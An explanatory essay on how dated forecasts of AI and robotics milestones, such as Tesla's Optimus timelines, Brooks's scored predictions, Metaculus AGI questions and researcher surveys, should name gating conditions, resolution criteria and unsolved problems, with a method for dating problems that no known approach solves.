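# What a dated prediction of AI or robotics progress must name: gating conditions and unsolved problems

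## What is a gating condition, and why does a dated prediction need one?

A dated prediction is a claim that a stated event will happen by a given date, or will not happen before it. Company heads, researchers and professional forecasters often make such predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, such as when a machine will be able to do a whole job or clean a house. Investors and governments plan around these dates. But a date alone doesn't explain why the event should happen then rather than ten years later. Most of the explanation comes from the gating conditions, which are the things that must be true before the event can happen.

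At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, said his company would be selling its humanoid robot Optimus to the public "probably by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027. CBS News' *Elon Musk, a fierce Davos critic, tells World Economic Forum* quotes him as saying of the robot that "you can basically ask it to do anything you like". The Irish Times' *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says* (2026) reports that sales would start once Tesla was confident that the robot's reliability, safety and range of functions were very high. These are loose conditions, because "very high" has no number attached and Tesla itself decides whether it is confident.

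Earlier that month, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, someone asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long humanoid robots would take to reach human-level ability. He answered, "This year" (Jacobs 2026, *Jensen Huang is calling it*). In the same session, Huang called fine motor skills extremely hard, because hands and motors are difficult to build and robots lack touch. He expected fine dexterity to arrive last, after walking and grasping. Jacobs reports no explanation of how robot hands would reach human level within twelve months. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes Huang calling the problem "a few-years-away problem" ten months earlier.

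Dismissals can be just as thin. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, put the words "pure fantasy thinking" in the headline, quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks on Musk's vision of robot assistants. A teaser line inside the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) reads, in part, "functional versions are decades away". (Brooks himself has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year, so the thinness here belongs to the headline.)

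A listener would quickly struggle to act on any of these claims. In February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a synchronised martial-arts routine with human performers at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The routine supports Huang's claim if human-level ability means moving like a trained dancer, but not if it means doing what human hands do in a kitchen, and his answer leaves both readings open. Someone who had read that functional humanoids are decades away could not tell whether the gala should shorten that estimate, or whether anything short of a functional humanoid would.

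Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* has a slightly better dismissal. It answers Huang by pointing out that the robots cannot fold blankets, which anyone can check. But if a robot folds a blanket next month, nobody need change their predicted date unless the predicted event depended on robots folding blankets. Today's failures become gating conditions only when someone explains which of them block the event.

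### The terms, with a bridge as the example

Suppose a county engineer predicts that a new bridge will open by the end of 2030. The opening is the milestone, the event being dated. Resolution criteria are the written rules a third party uses to decide whether the milestone has happened. "Open" could mean a ribbon-cutting, one lane for buses, or the first day any driver may cross in both directions, so the engineer should choose a definition well before 2030.

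Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues write in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously to be useful. They suspect that most past attempts to forecast AI went badly partly because their targets were vague. The most common target was a general notion of machine intelligence, and nobody had a metric for progress towards it.

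The bridge needs a permit, steel and a finished design. Each is a gating condition, something that must be true before the milestone can be reached by a given route. A route is one way of reaching the milestone, such as building a steel suspension bridge.

An intractable problem is a gating condition that no known method meets. If the river were a strait so wide that no existing cable could hold its own weight across it, the design would be intractable in this sense, however much money the county had. A shortage of steel would not be, because everyone knows how to get steel; it costs money and takes time. (Computer scientists use "intractable" for problems that take too long to compute, which is a different idea.)

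### Conditions, pace and routes

Halving the building crew would delay the bridge's opening, but the bridge can't open at all without the permit. A rough test is to suppose that a factor stays at its worst plausible value indefinitely. If the milestone would still arrive eventually, the factor affects only when it arrives.

The distinction between gating conditions and pacing factors blurs near a deadline, since a county with a crew of four will miss 2030 as surely as one with no permit. It still matters because extra effort on a pacing factor helps little until the gating condition is met. Doubling the crew, for example, does not get the county a permit. Some of the most impressive figures in robotics concern pace. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call that the company had installed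 most of a production line designed for a million robots a year. That production line will matter a great deal once the robot works, but it does not solve the problem of hands that wear out.

Whether a condition is necessary depends on the route taken to the milestone. A steel shortage prevents the construction of a steel bridge but not a concrete one. If the milestone is only that cars can cross the river, a tunnel or a ferry would also meet it.

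Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks, Lambert reports. A large fleet is a gating condition for this approach. Developers can instead train robots in simulated environments generated by Nvidia's Cosmos platform before using them in the real world. This makes the fleet optional, but the skills learnt in simulation must also work in the real world, and Scientific American warns that a task that is easy in a simulator can fail there because of friction, soft materials or odd lighting.

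A sceptic who shows that one route to a milestone is closed has not shown that the milestone is out of reach. Anyone who calls a condition necessary without naming a route is claiming that every route requires it, including routes nobody has thought of. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they point to one condition that now holds and forget the others on the same route.

At Davos, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the bolder claim that none of the firms making humanoids knows how to give them the intelligence that useful work requires. The remark appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. In the vocabulary above, LeCun thinks that every route these companies are on runs into an intractable problem. He may be wrong, but a company could show that by producing the method, so his scepticism is more useful than "decades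 away".

### Four questions

These definitions lead to four questions that a reader can put to any dated prediction, hopeful or sceptical.

1. What event does the date belong to?
2. What must come first?
3. How far off is each of those conditions?
4. What observation would move the date, and which way?

The answers can be short. The county engineer might say, "The bridge will open to all traffic by the end of 2030. The design is finished and the steel is ordered. The permit decision is due in March, and a refusal would add two years." Anyone who hears this knows to check the permit decision in March.

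Musk's claim has improved by this standard during 2026, and Tesla now has a decent answer to the second question. On the October call, Musk said Tesla first has to solve the AI, the electromechanical design, and reliability, which includes making a robot that does not wear out after a month of use. A Tesla engineer named the hand and custom gears as among the hardest pieces of hardware, and Musk agreed that the hand is the main issue.

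His answer to the third is weaker. He expects Tesla to solve all of it around the end of 2027, which is also when deliveries begin, so none of the conditions has an earlier date that an outsider could check. On the fourth, he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had pre-programmed, to come within a month or two. A video is weak evidence because, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, it may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene the makers arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle.

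The event is the least clearly defined part of the prediction, because several different milestones have been given roughly the same date. In January, the end of 2027 was the date for sales to the public. In October, it was the date for first deliveries to outside companies, for industrial work. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said that households might have Optimus in about a year, and that he expected Tesla to be building a useful version in large numbers by about the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla gave neither a price nor a specific date for first deliveries, according to Fakti's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*.

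According to The Irish Times, Musk's "very rough guess" in January 2025 for deliveries to other companies was the second half of 2026. That milestone has since moved back by 12 to 18 months. If Musk had listed the conditions his guess depended on, outsiders could now see which one was late.

Sceptics face the same questions. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics estimates, according to Newsroom America's summary, that robots are ten years from doing useful work in homes. His reason is that he considers the faith in more training data fundamentally flawed. But "useful work" needs a definition, and the summary doesn't include anything that would shorten his estimate to five years.

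Some good forecasts list no gating conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one from a 1995 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. This method, called trend extrapolation, dates a milestone by extending a measured curve, without listing what must be solved on the way. It worked with a sharp milestone and a long series of measurements, and readers could check whether the next program landed on the line. A forecaster with a curve like that can perhaps do without a list of conditions, but neither Musk nor Huang offered such a curve in these statements.

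### Probabilities and median dates

Careful forecasters often give the probability that a milestone will be reached by a certain date instead of naming a single year. Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2030 expects about three in ten of the claims she makes with that confidence to come true, so if 2030 passes without the event, that alone does not show she was wrong. Her probability for 2035 cannot be lower than her probability for 2030, because anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

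The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. For example, she might give it a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2045. Her median is the end of 2033, but she is not promising that the event will happen that year, and she leaves a 20% chance that it happens after 2045 or never. If her probability never reached 50%, she would have no median.

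Read literally, Musk's "probably by the end of next year" means a probability above 50% by the end of 2027, so his median date is no later than that. Hurst's ten years could be a median or a floor, a date before which he sees almost no chance, and a company deciding whether to build home robots would want to know which.

### A robot that tidies the house

One possible milestone is that a company sells households a robot that tidies an unfamiliar home with no remote operator. "Unfamiliar" means that the home was not in the robot's training data. "No remote operator" rules out teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, either for the whole job or only when the robot is stuck. The company 1X has a home robot, Neo, priced at $20,000, but according to Newsroom America it still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Neo might still meet a looser milestone, such as "a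 home robot on the market".

Engineers and commentators have named many candidate conditions for a robot of this kind. Leaving aside for now which of them are real gates and how far off each one is, the list runs roughly like this:

- Hands soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use.
- A sense of touch. Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Davos panel that robots lack the skin-like sensing of humans, as Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues (2026), in *Live from Davos 2026*, recorded.
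- Generalization, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.
- The ability to carry a long job through to the end, a whole room and not one cup.
- Judgement about risk and about things that look wrong. Shao Tianlan, who founded the robotics company Mech-Mind, called this an important next leap.
- Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed without human help under the conditions of real use. It has to be high enough for the remote operator to go home. Jake Loosararian of Gecko Robotics told the same panel that many robots still depend on teleoperation.
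- Durability over years of daily work.
- Safety around people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids working in a care home in 2036 and write that this future stays fiction without robotics safety. Brooks, whom Scientific American quotes, advises people to keep three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is hard to do in most kitchens.
- A price that households will pay. Rus said she could supply a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but that it might cost half a million dollars.
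- Factories and suppliers able to make the thing in quantity. Musk told shareholders in December that almost every component of Optimus is new.

Some of these probably gate only some routes. A robot on a wide wheeled base doesn't need to balance on two legs, which removes part of the safety problem. If a robot can tidy by sight alone and touch only makes it faster, touch is a pacing factor. Price gates a sale to households but not a laboratory demonstration, so a half-million-dollar robot could tidy every room it entered without meeting this milestone.

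## Which event is the date attached to?

Tesla has dated several milestones to the end of 2027, but they could easily fall years apart. Rodney Brooks built the predictions in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) around such gaps. He began by observing that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after a proof of concept. He then put dates on about forty events in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050.

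He used three labels. "NET 2030" means the event will happen no earlier than 2030. "BY 2030" means it will have happened by then. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which he counts as not before 2050, when he will be 95.

One of his entries is a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, including steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He gave it three dates: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and an affordable product no earlier than 2035. "Home robots will be here soon" could refer to any of these three events. The entry only requires the robot to get around the home, not to pick anything up.

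Driverless taxis get an even longer ladder:

- A first service in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day: no earlier than 2021.
- The same kind of service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028.
- A service in one major city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within a limited area: no earlier than 2032.
- A service on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York: no earlier than 2035.

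All four are "driverless taxis", and 14 years separate the first date from the last.

Brooks names far fewer conditions. His only comment on the home robot in 2018 was that what is easy for humans is still very hard for robots. For an AI system with the continuous existence of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), he wrote that he would need a whole new blog post to explain. He did name conditions for some predictions. Taxis that double as privately driven cars, for example, require sensors cheap enough that the car still makes economic sense when its owner drives it and leaves them unused, and anyone can follow the price of sensors. But a reader who doubts the 2030 date for an expensive home robot can dispute little except Brooks's judgement, which rested on 42 years in the field when he made the prediction.

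Brooks's later predictions, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, do somewhat better. He dropped the individual dates and described what will and won't happen by 1 January 2036. For self-driving cars, he said to watch the rate at which humans intervene, because he thinks it will determine profitability. For humanoids, he named a condition, predicting that walking models will stay too unsafe to be near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems. He also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", which has no number attached and will be hard for anyone else to score.

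### How Brooks scores himself

Of the 18 rows in his table on cars, 17 give only a "no earlier than" date, if "not in my lifetime" counts as one. The exception, a city closing a large area to human drivers, also has a latest date of 2031.

"No earlier than" predictions are hard to get wrong in a field that moves slowly. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked the prediction correct but called the date "probably wildly optimistic". He now says the same of his dates for people on Mars, and expects to mark those "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. Such predictions count as correct even if the event never happens, so a long run of correct ones doesn't show that the forecaster could have named the year.

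Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He found this ironic because he thinks many readers in 2018 took him for a pessimist.

He also seems to use his "no earlier than" label in two ways. In mid-2026 he wrote that the 2030 and 2035 dates for home-robot products were "in real danger", because no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could do the job. But slow progress makes a no-earlier-than date more likely to hold. He seems to be treating 2030 as the year he expects the product, and many readers probably do the same. The entry for dexterous robot hands avoids the confusion by predicting that they will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, with the note "I hope!" That prediction could be proved wrong by hands that arrive too early or too late.

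In January 2025 Brooks added a verdict he calls "hemming and hawing". It applies when something looks like the event he said would take much longer, but the companies have not delivered what they promised. Flying cars are one example. In 2018 the term meant vehicles that could both drive on roads and fly. It has since come to mean electric multi-rotor helicopters, some of which have no wheels.

The other example is the taxi that goes anywhere within a limited area. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, appeared to offer this in San Francisco, eight years before the earliest date Brooks had given. He declined to count it because remote staff can step in when a car gets stuck. His prediction was eight years too pessimistic if the event is a passenger riding with nobody in the front seats, but it has not been shown wrong if the event is a car that needs no human help.

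Brooks may well be right that people in 2018 had the second event in mind. However, the taxi entries from 2018 don't mention remote help, so he supplied the deciding rule after seeing the result. He is also the only judge. This is a common problem when forecasters don't write down their resolution criteria, and Brooks has been more open about it than most.

Brooks's 50-city prediction avoids this problem because he expects it to hold under both his original definition and a looser one. That makes it a much stronger claim than the one about San Francisco. In mid-2026 he relaxed the definition to count services with remote helpers and exclude only those with a safety driver in a front seat. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, so it would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove him wrong.

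### Four time scales

Brooks has a theory about why people give such early dates. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that forecasters jump between processes that run at very different speeds:

1. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and some take longer. A gold rush often follows, with a major tweak every six months or so.
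2. Hype has no stated duration, but his example took about a year. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advert for AI agents, and by August 2026 it was hard to find an AI advert on a bus that was about anything else.
3. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
4. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

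Someone who starts paying attention during the gold rush sees a breakthrough twice a year, and may assume that factories and households will change at the same pace.

The durations are less well supported. Brooks chose the examples himself and doesn't compare them with technologies that spread quickly. He also chose the starting point for each duration. He describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as sixty years in the making, roughly the time since researchers settled on the dominant model of an artificial neuron in 1960. In his January scorecard, he dated the key paper for the same technology to June 2017 and its general acceptance as the next big thing to 2023, about six years later. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure the time between different events, so we can't use this example to judge whether ten to twenty years is the right range.

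His scorecard also contains a case that fits the theory badly. SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in the rocket's first eight years, and the total had reached 582 eight years later. Brooks calculated sustained growth of 38% a year, which he called very high for any complex technology and said he had not foreseen. It is debatable whether a rocket can ever reach "mass adoption", but Falcon 9 is hardware, and it reached 582 launches within about 16 years.

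A reader objected in the comments that although the car took 50 years to become commonplace, the cycles might be getting shorter and generative AI might need only ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that there was no reason to assume it. He can reasonably ask for evidence from anyone who claims an exception, but he offered no figures on adoption speeds either. Comparing how quickly older and newer technologies spread would help answer the question. Without that comparison, his durations are best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

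The stages remain valid even if the durations are wrong. Another reader suggested a version for companies buying their first automated system. The machine first works in a demonstration, then does the buyer's own task repeatedly, and finally the rest of the company adopts it. A seller could honestly call any of these stages "deployment".

### When one event is a bundle of several

Some milestones combine several requirements and are reached only when the last one is met. In 2018 Brooks predicted a conversational agent that would keep long-term context and avoid recognisable patterns. When ChatGPT gained a voice, he wrote that half of this had happened.

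The best-known bundle in AI forecasting is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the dates of future events. One of its questions concerns the first "general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the page as it stood in March 2026, the criteria require "a single unified software system" that can, among other things:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try hard to unmask it as a machine;
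- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields;
- control a suitable robot well enough to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions.

If T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates on which a single system first meets each requirement and goes on meeting it, the date of the whole bundle is the latest of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

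Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has already reached the exam score, and expects it to pass the conversation test in 2027 and assemble the model car in 2033. Her date for general AI is 2033. A breakthrough that brings the conversation test forward by a year doesn't change that date, but if robot hands need three more years than she expected, it moves to 2036, even though her view of machine reasoning hasn't changed.

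Metaculus publishes one date for the whole bundle of requirements, so an outsider can't see which requirement forecasters expect to take longest. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a median of April 2030 with 1,499 forecasters. By March 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was September 2032. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about robots or about the conversation test, or the newcomers may have been more cautious. The published date is compatible with all of these explanations, though each would mean something different to a software company.

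The robotics requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it takes only one demonstration. A robot that failed at the model car 99 times and succeeded once would qualify. That success would be the laboratory demonstration in Brooks's sequence of home-robot milestones, and it would provide very little evidence about when anyone could buy a robot that assembles things.

An early version of a weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, has almost the same title but no robot. The system must pass an easier conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score 600 or so on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. A confident and credible statement from the developers could settle the question without a public demonstration.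 Someone who reads that "Metaculus expects AGI" by some year needs to know which question the year came from. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the board, and it has no agreed definition.)

### All tasks and all occupations

In surveys of researchers, wording alone can shift the predicted date by decades. The research group AI Impacts has run such a survey since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results published in September 2026. The researchers' combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098.

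An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the authors are unsure why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and in how the questions were asked may explain part of it.

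One plausible guess is that "all occupations" leads people to picture the hardest job they can think of, such as nursing or plumbing, while "all tasks" stays abstract. Another is that people slip from asking when machines could do a job to asking when employers, regulators and customers would allow it. In Brooks's terms, that is a jump from the first time scale to the third or fourth.

The date for "all tasks" was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Over eight years of AI progress, the estimate moved 19 years earlier, about a third of the gap between the two wordings in the latest round. A newspaper could give either 2042 or 2098 as the year AI researchers expect full automation and be quoting the survey correctly.

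Both dates depend on how the survey's analysts processed the researchers' answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the method used in the earlier rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then combined the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls. In the round that produced these dates, only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses, and the survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers date from December 2024, so they miss nearly two years of rapid progress.

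Excluding physical work from the definition doesn't guarantee an earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which is later than the 2042 date for "all tasks", including physical ones. Different people answered the two surveys, so we can't tell how much the definition affected the dates.

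At the other extreme, 22.3% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll said that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the poll, which defined AGI as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but it shows that a date for "AGI" can fall in the past or in the second half of the century, depending on who answers and what they take the word to mean.

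### The measuring instrument

A forecaster can avoid these arguments by attaching the date to a number, such as a score on a particular test. The measurement then becomes part of the event. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build such a forecast but found that the public records could not support it, and audited the records instead.

The plan was to relate training compute, the total calculation used to train a system, to the time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If longer horizons reliably accompany more compute, a forecaster can estimate when developers will reach a given level of compute and use the relationship to predict the horizon. To fit that relationship, she needs both numbers for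 the same systems.

Costa collected 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and found both a compute estimate and a METR horizon for only seven. All 35 systems with openly available weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The records are least complete for the newest commercial systems, which most forecasts are about.

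The test can also change before a forecast's date arrives. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, so two systems one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. If that held generally, a trend that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, with no change in the systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to quite large. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

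Scores also depend on the tools a system has, how much computing it may use while answering, and who or what grades the answers. A prediction that "AI will score 90% by 2028" specifies none of these, and allowing more computing could make it come true without a better model.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he selected its 62 systems largely for the analysis he had hoped to run. That selection probably inflates his finding that 73.2% of the substantive measurements in his record come from METR's programme, since he was looking for METR's horizons. The gap between compute and horizons is harder to attribute to the selection, although it too describes his sample and not every system released. The gap is also only in public knowledge. Developers know how much compute they used and can run their own tests, so they may be able to fit a curve that nobody outside can check.

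## How can a forecaster tell hard engineering from a problem nobody knows how to solve?

An engineer planning a bridge can schedule the concrete work because contractors know from experience how long it takes. If the design calls for a cable stronger than any that exists, she has no such experience to rely on. She can still estimate when the cable will be available, but she has to use another method, and the range around her estimate could be decades wide.

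In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish between problems that need grind and problems that need insight. Grind means applying hard work and resources to a problem, with confidence that they will be enough. Their extreme example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which follows a fairly predictable curve because the efforts of many engineers average out. They add that project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in it. Problems that need insight require new and unexpected ideas. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has remained unproved since 1859.

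The difference between hard engineering and a problem nobody knows how to solve is one of degree, and people can easily misjudge where a problem falls. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that ten men spend two months studying it. They thought they faced hard engineering, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of a list of problems that included language, forming concepts and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, because the organisers were leading experts with a well-organised plan, computers could already do mathematics that took people years to learn, and there was no reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder.

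Later forecasters did no better. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If these forecasters had been estimating how long known work would take, later predictions should have given shorter times.

Assuming that hard engineering will be enough can make a forecast more reliable only if the forecaster first shows that no new idea is necessary. Armstrong and colleagues find few AI predictions with a convincing case for this.

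### How chipmakers marked what they couldn't yet make

The semiconductor industry built this distinction into its planning. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, was the work of 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Its tables listed the properties chips would need over the following 15 years for the industry to keep up with Moore's law. For example, the spacing of features on memory chips had to shrink from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 22 in 2016. The roadmap defined "production" as two companies each making 10,000 parts a month.

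Colours showed how close the industry was to meeting each requirement:

- White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it.
- Yellow meant that they knew of a solution they could manufacture.
- Red meant that nobody knew of one, at least not with reasonable confidence.

The year above a red number was when the industry would need a solution, not a forecast of when someone would find one. Readers evidently confused the two, because ITRS warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number, whatever its colour, as certain to be implemented.

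Red also covered two different situations. In the first, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. In the second, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because progress would end or because a workaround would make the requirement irrelevant. A reader planning a factory would want to know which situation applied, but couldn't tell from the colour alone.

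In the 1999 edition, the red numbers were concentrated beyond the 100-nanometre generation of chips, which the industry expected to reach in 2005. Semiconductor Digest quoted Paolo Gargini of Intel as seeing no limitations for five years and "formidable obstacles" after that. People called this barrier the Red Brick Wall. Two years later, ITRS said that chipmakers might hit it as early as 2003, because they were shrinking their chips faster than planned. A forecaster who only extended the curve would have taken the faster shrinking as a reason for optimism.

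Chipmakers got past the wall. By 2016 they were producing chips of the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, according to *Looking to the Future*, an article on the roadmap's final edition. (Those names had by then stopped matching any single measurement on the chip, so they exaggerate the progress somewhat.) Three of the roadmap's "grand challenges" from 2001 turned out differently:

- The insulating layer inside transistors had become so thin that current leaked through it. ITRS expected low-power chips to need a new "high-κ" material by around 2005. Intel began selling chips with one in 2007.
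- Chipmakers also needed a new shape of transistor. One candidate was the FinFET, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. ITRS thought that such a design might enter manufacturing by about 2007, and Intel's version went on sale in 2012.
- ITRS expected the discs of silicon from which chips are cut to grow from 300 to 450 millimetres across, but called it "far from clear" that the existing method of growing crystals could do this affordably. In 2016 leading chips still came from 300-millimetre discs.

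So one solution came about two years late and another about five, while the industry went without the third. This record is encouraging, but a poor guide to how quickly unsolved problems get solved in general. Researchers were already studying several replacement materials in 2001, and the FinFET already had a name. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) offered an alternative definition of a "red brick" as something requiring billions of dollars of research investment, which sounds more like expensive, laborious engineering than a problem nobody knows how to solve. The roadmap also existed to steer research money towards the red numbers, so its warnings probably helped get those problems solved.

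Engineers in other fields often use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle; at level 9, a complete system has proved successful in actual operation. The scale helps separate a laboratory demonstration from a product, but it doesn't measure how fast a technology is advancing. A technology at level 4 might be two years from level 9, or it might need an idea that nobody has had.

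### Three grades for a gating condition

A forecaster can borrow the roadmap's colours and add a measured rate. Each condition then gets one of three grades.

| Grade | Evidence for it | How to date it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Someone has reached the needed level repeatedly, under the conditions the milestone requires, and outsiders can check it | Schedule the remaining building, testing and approval |
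| Improving | A method works below the needed level, and several results on the same test show how fast it is getting better | Divide the remaining gap by the rate |
| Intractable | Nobody has shown a method, or every known method has levelled off below the needed level | Estimate a waiting time, with a very wide range |

Suppose a robot fails to tidy 20% of the rooms it enters, the milestone allows 1%, and the failure rate has been halving every year. Reaching 1% takes a little over four halvings, so the robot should meet the condition in a little over four years at that rate. If each halving takes two years, it should take nearly nine. But if the failure rate has been stuck at 5% for three years despite serious attempts to lower it, the condition belongs in the intractable grade, even though the robot succeeds in 95% of rooms.

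The grade depends on the required performance and cost as much as on the task. Rus's half-million-dollar dishwashing robot would be good evidence that a machine can wash dishes, but doing it at a household price might still be graded as improving or intractable. "Robots can grasp objects" can't be graded until someone specifies which objects, how often and at what cost.

A single success below the needed level is hard to classify. It shows that a method exists, but one result doesn't give a rate of progress that a forecaster could extrapolate to the goal. Until someone repeats the measurement, the forecast's range of dates should be nearly as wide as for a problem nobody knows how to solve.

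Grades also make disagreements easier to settle. LeCun and the companies he criticises could check whether the intelligence of humanoid robots is intractable or improving by agreeing on a test with unfamiliar tasks, running it every six months, and seeing whether the success rate rises.

### Dating a missing idea

An intractable problem still needs a probability if it stands in the way of a dated milestone. There is a simple rule for the case where a problem has been open for n years and the forecaster knows nothing else about it. The chance that someone solves it within the next m years is:

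m / (n + m)

For a problem that has been open for 50 years, the chance of a solution in the next 10 is 10/60, or about 17%.

Let T be the number of years from the problem's appearance to its eventual solution. Without other information, today is equally likely to be any point in that period, so the fraction already passed, n/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The problem is solved within the next m years if T is at most n + m, which means that n/T is at least n/(n + m). The probability of that is 1 − n/(n + m), or m/(n + m).

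The resulting range is very wide. The 50-year-old problem has a 10% chance of being solved within about five and a half years and a 10% chance of staying unsolved for at least another 450 years. The median is 50 more years.

Years are a crude measure, though, because a problem that three people worked on for decades may now have thousands working on it. The forecaster can count research effort instead. If researchers have spent 10,000 person-years on the problem so far and will spend another 10,000 in the next decade, the chance of a solution in that decade is 10,000/20,000, or 50%. Growth in effort of about 7% a year is enough to double the running total in roughly ten years.

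The same problem therefore has a 17% or a 50% chance of being solved by the same date, depending on what we count. Effort is usually the better measure if anyone has decent figures for it, but a forecaster should say which measure she used.

Both versions assume that the problem has a solution, that someone will eventually find it, that there is nothing special about today, and that the problem has a clear starting date. The second version also assumes that an hour of future work is worth as much as an hour of past work. If the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that no solution exists, she should multiply each probability by 0.8, which gives about 13% and 40%.

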